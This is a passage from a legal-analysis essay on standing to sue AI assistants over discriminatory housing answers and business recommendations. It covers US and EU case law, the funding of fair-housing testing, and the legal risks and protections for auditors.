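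Trial judges have been more willing to let individuals sue. In *Chapuis v. Forest Hill Group LLC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee, a wheelchair user visited an apartment complex and alleged that more than forty barriers deterred him from renting there. The owner called him a serial filer and argued that the newer limits on organizations should also apply to him. In August 2025 the judge rejected both arguments because the plaintiff was suing over his own experience of the building.

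### What an organization must show

Nonprofits bring many of the cases that rest on testing, and their standing to sue has weakened more than that of individuals. In *Havens* the Court also let HOME sue in its own name, reasoning that HOME was injured if the company's steering had "perceptibly impaired" its counseling and referral services and so drained its resources. Lower courts came to read this as a general rule that an organization has standing whenever it diverts resources to oppose a defendant.

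In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the reading of *Havens* that let an organization sue because it had spent money responding to a defendant's conduct. Medical associations opposed to abortion had sued over looser rules for the drug mifepristone, citing the studies, petitions and public education they had paid for in response. The Court unanimously held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing", and called *Havens* an unusual case. HOME, the fair housing group in *Havens*, ran a counseling service, and false information had directly interfered with it, much as defective goods harm a retailer. The associations also suggested that if they could not sue, perhaps nobody could. The Court replied that this is no reason to find standing, and that some issues belong to the political process.

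In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit applied the ruling to a fair-housing group in *Fair Housing Center of Metropolitan Detroit v. Singh Senior Living, LLC*. The group had tested whether senior housing would provide sign-language services. The trial judge had found standing because the group spent money on testing and on countering what it found. The appeals court vacated that decision and sent the case back so that the group could try to show interference with its "core business activities". It left open whether receiving false information might count.

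The Connecticut Fair Housing Center fared worse in the Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026). The center had sued a company that screens tenants for landlords, saying it had diverted staff to investigate the company, help applicants and rewrite its own training on criminal records. On February 20, the judges called the case indistinguishable from that of the medical associations. The center had asked to withdraw its claims five months after oral argument, but the court refused, remarking that other courts deny such requests when a party may be trying to avoid a bad precedent.

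The rulings give a fairly clear picture of which losses count:

| What the organization says it lost | Enough for standing? |
|---|---|
| False information made its housing counseling less effective (*Havens*) | Yes, if proved |
| A new law made each conversation with a voter longer, so it reached fewer people (a 2017 Fifth Circuit case) | Yes |
| Money for testers and for analyzing the tests (*Azalea Garden*) | No, because testing is its routine work |
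| Staff time moved away from a conference, with no sign that the conference suffered (*Azalea Garden*) | No |
| Studies, petitions and public education (*Alliance*) | No |
| Training rewritten to cover the defendant's product (*CoreLogic*) | No |

In *LA Fair Housing Action v. Azalea Garden* (2023), which predates *Alliance*, the Fifth Circuit also raised a problem for groups that regularly run tests. Work against discrimination seems to advance such a group's mission, so it is hard for the group to call that work an injury.

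An organization therefore has to run a service and show that the defendant's conduct made that service worse before the organization spent anything in response. Suppose advisers at a tenants' center use an assistant to look for apartments, and it wrongly reports no vacancies when they enter clients with Black-sounding names. The advisers have to telephone landlords instead, which cuts the number of clients they see from ten a day to eight. The center can prove this from its appointment book. A research group that only audits AI agents will almost never qualify, because it has no such service for the conduct to disrupt.

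A membership organization can also sue on behalf of a member who could have sued alone, though usually for an injunction and not for damages. For example, an association of minority-owned contractors could sue on behalf of its roofers.

### The tenant-screening company

The rest of the CoreLogic judgment is even more relevant to AI agents because it concerns who causes a refusal. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, to move in with her. In April 2016 the property manager, WinnResidential, ran his details through CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic product that searches criminal records. The report read "Record(s) Found", and the manager turned him down. The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which the court there later withdrew. Mikhail could not move in until June 2017.

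Arroyo sued CoreLogic under the Fair Housing Act, arguing that its tenant screening has a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants. The trial judge held that the act did not reach a company that doesn't decide who gets an apartment. The Second Circuit disagreed, holding that the act excludes no class of defendant and that anyone who makes housing unavailable for a forbidden reason can be liable. But the plaintiff has to show a direct relation between the defendant's conduct and the harm, and liability generally doesn't extend past the first step after that conduct.

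By that measure, CoreLogic was too far removed from the refusal. The landlord chose which offenses counted, how far back to look, which employees saw the full record and what message came with the report. It also decided whether to investigate and whether to refuse. In its default message, CoreLogic told the landlord to verify the records and follow the landlord's own policies. WinnResidential had set the software to hide the details from on-site staff, and the leasing agent refused Mikhail without checking.

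Arroyo also relied on the "cat's paw" theory, under which a biased person can be liable for a decision that someone else makes on their advice. The court said the theory applies only if the decision-maker is a mere conduit for the other's bias. In this case, the landlord had set its own policies, and CoreLogic had supplied accurate records that matched those policies.

### Four plaintiffs against an AI agent

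A Black volunteer logs in to an assistant under her own name and asks about vacancies in a building. The assistant falsely tells her there are none, but tells a white volunteer about two. She is almost in Coleman's position, and the ban on false statements about availability applies to more than just landlords.

She also has to show that the assistant misled her because of her race and not at random, which takes repeated requests. Her odds are better than those of the roofer in the earlier example. Suppose the assistant wrongly reports that a building is full in 5% of answers to white users and 15% of answers to Black users. If being Black never prevents the error, race accounts for two in three of the errors Black users receive, compared with as few as one in seven of the roofer's omissions.

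A tester has weaker grounds to sue over an omission than over a false statement. An assistant that lists three apartments has not claimed that a fourth is taken, unless it presents the list as complete. Auditors of housing assistants should therefore add a codebook item for claims of completeness, such as "these are the only vacancies".

In most of the audits in the earlier sections, software sent requests under invented names. The software isn't a person, and the invented user has no rights. The researcher is a person, but the agent reacted to the race of someone who doesn't exist. The researcher could argue that the act forbids false statements to any person because of race, without specifying whose race. But Coleman sued over a lie that employees told her because of her own race, and judges who were uneasy about Laufer's 600 lawsuits are unlikely to welcome a claim based on 14.8 million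 prompts.

It makes sense to use scripts to find a gap and to have affected users sue over it. A script can screen thousands of combinations of cue and request. The auditor then asks volunteers from the affected group, and a matched group of others, to send the requests that best revealed the gap from their own accounts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo's study of 800 real users, described earlier, shows that people will do this. The scripted results are still useful, because an auditor who cannot sue can testify as the plaintiff's expert witness.

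**A firm that the agent leaves out.** The roofer whose inclusion rate falls from 40% to 30% has real business losses, so she does not need to rely on tester standing. But she would struggle to trace a lost job to an answer she never saw. Her best precedent is *Northeastern Florida Contractors v. Jacksonville* (1993), in which builders challenged a city program that set aside contracts for minority-owned firms. The Supreme Court held that their injury was the inability to compete on an equal footing, so they did not have to show that they would have won a contract. On that reasoning, the roofer's injury is the ten-point drop itself, which a paired test measures. A court might decline to extend the case from a city's rules to a private company's software.

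If a paired test showed that an AI assistant recommended a business owner less often than her matched counterpart, she would have to estimate the jobs she lost. Her website's records can show how many visitors come from the assistant and how many of them hire her. An expert can combine these figures with the gap found in the test to estimate her expected loss. To have standing, she needs to show only a likely loss that is fairly traceable to the defendant, which is easier to prove than the but-for causation that Section 1981 requires later in the case.

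A developer sued by either of these plaintiffs can argue that the assistant only makes suggestions and that the user decides. It can cite the CoreLogic judgment and liken its own notice that the assistant makes mistakes to CrimSAFE's message to verify the records.

An assistant's recommendation differs from CoreLogic's screening in two important ways. WinnResidential chose the criteria and could open the full record, while a homeowner who reads three names chose no criteria and can't see the firms left out, so the developer can't attribute a roofer's omission to the user's decision. CoreLogic's records were also accurate and matched what the landlord had asked for, whereas nobody asks an assistant to weigh a firm owner's ethnicity.

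The Second Circuit listed racial steering by real estate agents among the conduct that the Fair Housing Act can reach. The agent's client also makes the final choice, but from a selection the agent has already narrowed. An assistant that suggests neighborhoods is closer to that agent than to a database of criminal records. The comparison is weaker for lost business, because the roofer loses money only if a homeowner then picks someone else.

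The developer's argument is weakest when the agent acts on its own. If a user tells it to book a roofer and it books one, no person reviews the agent's choice before it causes harm. The argument is strongest for software that a business configures. PERQ, which supplied the leasing chatbot in the Illinois voucher case, could have argued that the refusals were the landlord's policy. However, its chatbot announced the refusals itself, which CrimSAFE did not do.

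### Courts and agencies outside Article III

Article III binds only federal courts. The Fair Housing Act also lets plaintiffs sue in state court, where judges apply their own state's rules on standing even to federal claims. In his *TransUnion* dissent, Justice Thomas warned that the ruling might be a hollow victory for companies, since it could leave state courts as the only forum for such cases. Defendants usually prefer to move federal claims to federal court. But if the plaintiff lacks Article III standing, the federal judge has to send the case back, so a developer that wants to stay in federal court must argue that the plaintiff has standing.

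State rules vary widely. Many states copy the federal test, but North Carolina's highest court held in 2021 that the breach of a statutory right is enough to sue. In California, a person who visits a website intending to use its services can sue over discriminatory terms under the Unruh Act without signing up (*White v. Square*, 2019), but a tester with no such intention probably can't. Organizations can sue more easily there. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court let a group sue under the unfair competition law because it had spent staff time responding to a practice that threatened its mission, a theory federal courts now reject.

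The District of Columbia comes closest to giving auditors standing by statute. Its consumer protection act lets individuals and nonprofits sue over goods or services they obtained in order to test or evaluate them. The suit must still challenge a practice the act forbids, such as a false claim that an assistant's recommendations are impartial.

Government agencies can sue without showing a private injury. The US Department of Justice has run a fair-housing testing program since the early 1990s and can sue over a pattern of discrimination. New York City's human rights commission also sends out testers. Agencies can demand internal records too, which would show whether a gap comes from an AI agent's searches or its final choices. A private auditor can give an agency the results of a paired test as a reason to investigate.

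European law relies less on injured individuals to sue. In the *Feryn* case (2008), the director of a Belgian firm that installed garage doors said publicly that he would not hire immigrants, because customers didn't want them in their homes. Belgium's equality body sued without naming any rejected applicant. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a statement is direct discrimination even without an identifiable victim, and that member states may let equality bodies bring such cases.

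Two EU directives from 2024 set minimum standards for equality bodies, and member states had to put these standards into national law by June 2026. Every body must be able to take part in court cases, but each country can choose whether its bodies act for victims, support them or sue in their own name. Only a body that can sue in its own name could take an agent to court based on scripted tests alone. Under the Race Equality Directive, once claimants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove that there was none. A well-controlled paired test should count as such a fact.

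Since 2006, France's criminal code has made discrimination an offense even if the victim asked for the service only to expose discrimination. The provision refers to people who asked, so it seems to require a human tester.

The EU's Representative Actions Directive lets approved organizations, such as consumer groups, seek an injunction without proving that any consumer lost money. It covers the Digital Services Act and laws on unfair commercial practices, but not the Race Equality Directive. A consumer group could therefore sue over undisclosed paid placement, while a case about discrimination based on owners' ethnicity would usually fall to an equality body. EU law also requires national consumer authorities to have the power to make test purchases, under a cover identity if necessary.

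### Who pays for the tests

A right to sue is of little use if nobody can pay to gather the evidence. In US housing, much of the money for testing comes from HUD's Fair Housing Initiatives Program. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (2026) reports that the private groups at risk handle three-quarters of the country's housing discrimination complaints. HUD planned to end the funding for investigations and testing, and to put most of the 2025 money into five large awards.

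According to the National Fair Housing Alliance, one of the plaintiffs, Judge Myong J. Joun of the federal court in Massachusetts set aside HUD's 2025 funding notices on August 26, 2026, and ordered HUD to distribute the money as it had the year before. He found that HUD's explanation "belies credulity" and that its stated reasons were pretexts. The Alliance also says that courts stopped two earlier attempts to cut the program, in March and June 2025. The order was temporary and did not cover the 2026 notices, which the plaintiffs have also challenged.

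For now, the ruling lets local groups keep testing landlords and leasing chatbots. It does little for tests of general assistants, most of which don't involve housing. A university or a newspaper can afford to run those tests, and a lawyer's time will cost far more than the roofing test, which costs about $95.

### Whether the testing is lawful

An auditor who automates a chatbot's website may break the developer's terms of service. OpenAI's 2024 terms, for example, barred users from extracting output automatically. The first concern is whether this is a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a license plate for money had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database,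 whatever his reason. The ruling limits the offense to entering parts of a computer that are closed to the user.

A federal judge in Washington, DC, had already reached a similar result in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). Researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job websites to check whether the sites' algorithms discriminated, and the judge held that merely breaking a website's terms is not a crime under the act. The preamble to the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems likewise advises against criminal liability where the only ground is a breach of terms of service.

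The risk grows when a company tries to keep the auditor out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found a violation because a company kept accessing Facebook after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, the researchers stayed logged out, which is safer, but they controlled the browser with a common testing tool modified to work better for web scraping, and they set their location by using changing Dutch home internet connections. An auditor who used the same tools to get around a block would be in a much weaker legal position.

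Breach of contract is the more realistic legal risk. In 2022, an appeals court found that the data company hiQ probably didn't violate the computer-crime law by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, the trial judge held that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake accounts. Damages for a thousand unwanted chatbot requests would be tiny. The developer could respond more effectively by closing the tester's account, as Facebook did in 2021 to New York University researchers studying its political advertising.

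Paired tests of users with a history depend on invented accounts, which are the hardest part to defend because the auditor has to lie to the developer. The deception is no greater than Coleman's, which courts have long tolerated. An auditor can limit it by using real volunteers where possible, creating few accounts, and deleting them afterwards. Tests through the API avoid most of these problems because developers expect automated requests there, and the auditor can open the account in her own name and describe the invented user in the prompt. Although API tests are the most lawful, they are also the least representative.

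Several proposals would protect auditors. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers asked AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith. Companies already make such promises to people who look for security flaws, and US prosecutors have had a policy since 2022 of not charging good-faith security research. That policy defines the research as finding flaws that could be exploited, so a study of biased recommendations doesn't clearly qualify. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US Senate bill first introduced in 2022, would shield researchers who collect public data from social media, but it wasn't written with AI assistants in mind.

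### What the Digital Services Act adds

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. The designation brings extra duties under the Digital Services Act, three of which concern testing. A company has four months to comply after the Commission notifies it, so these duties begin to bind OpenAI around the end of December 2026.

The lightest form of access is to data that anyone can see on the service. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can ask for it if they are independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks in the EU, such as discrimination. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, including through terms that forbade scraping. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot's answers aren't public data, because each one exists only for the user who asked. Researchers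 could reply that anyone can get such an answer from the logged-out site. No court has decided the question.

Getting access to internal data takes longer but reveals more. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the applicant's independence, funding and security before requesting the data from the company. For OpenAI, whose EU base is in Dublin, this would be Ireland's media regulator. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. A vetted researcher could ask how often ChatGPT named each roofing firm in a city over six months, and would get a count of what real users saw instead of an estimate from a few thousand requests. The count couldn't show whether a firm would have appeared more often under another owner's name, so a paired test would still be needed for that.

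The act also requires the company to pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditors check whether the company has met its duties, such as assessing the risk of discrimination, but they don't rule on whether the assistant treated a particular firm unfairly. Someone who has run a paired test can use the published report to see whether the company looked for the same difference in treatment. If ChatGPT follows the timetable of the first platforms the Commission designated, its first audit report will become public around March 2028.
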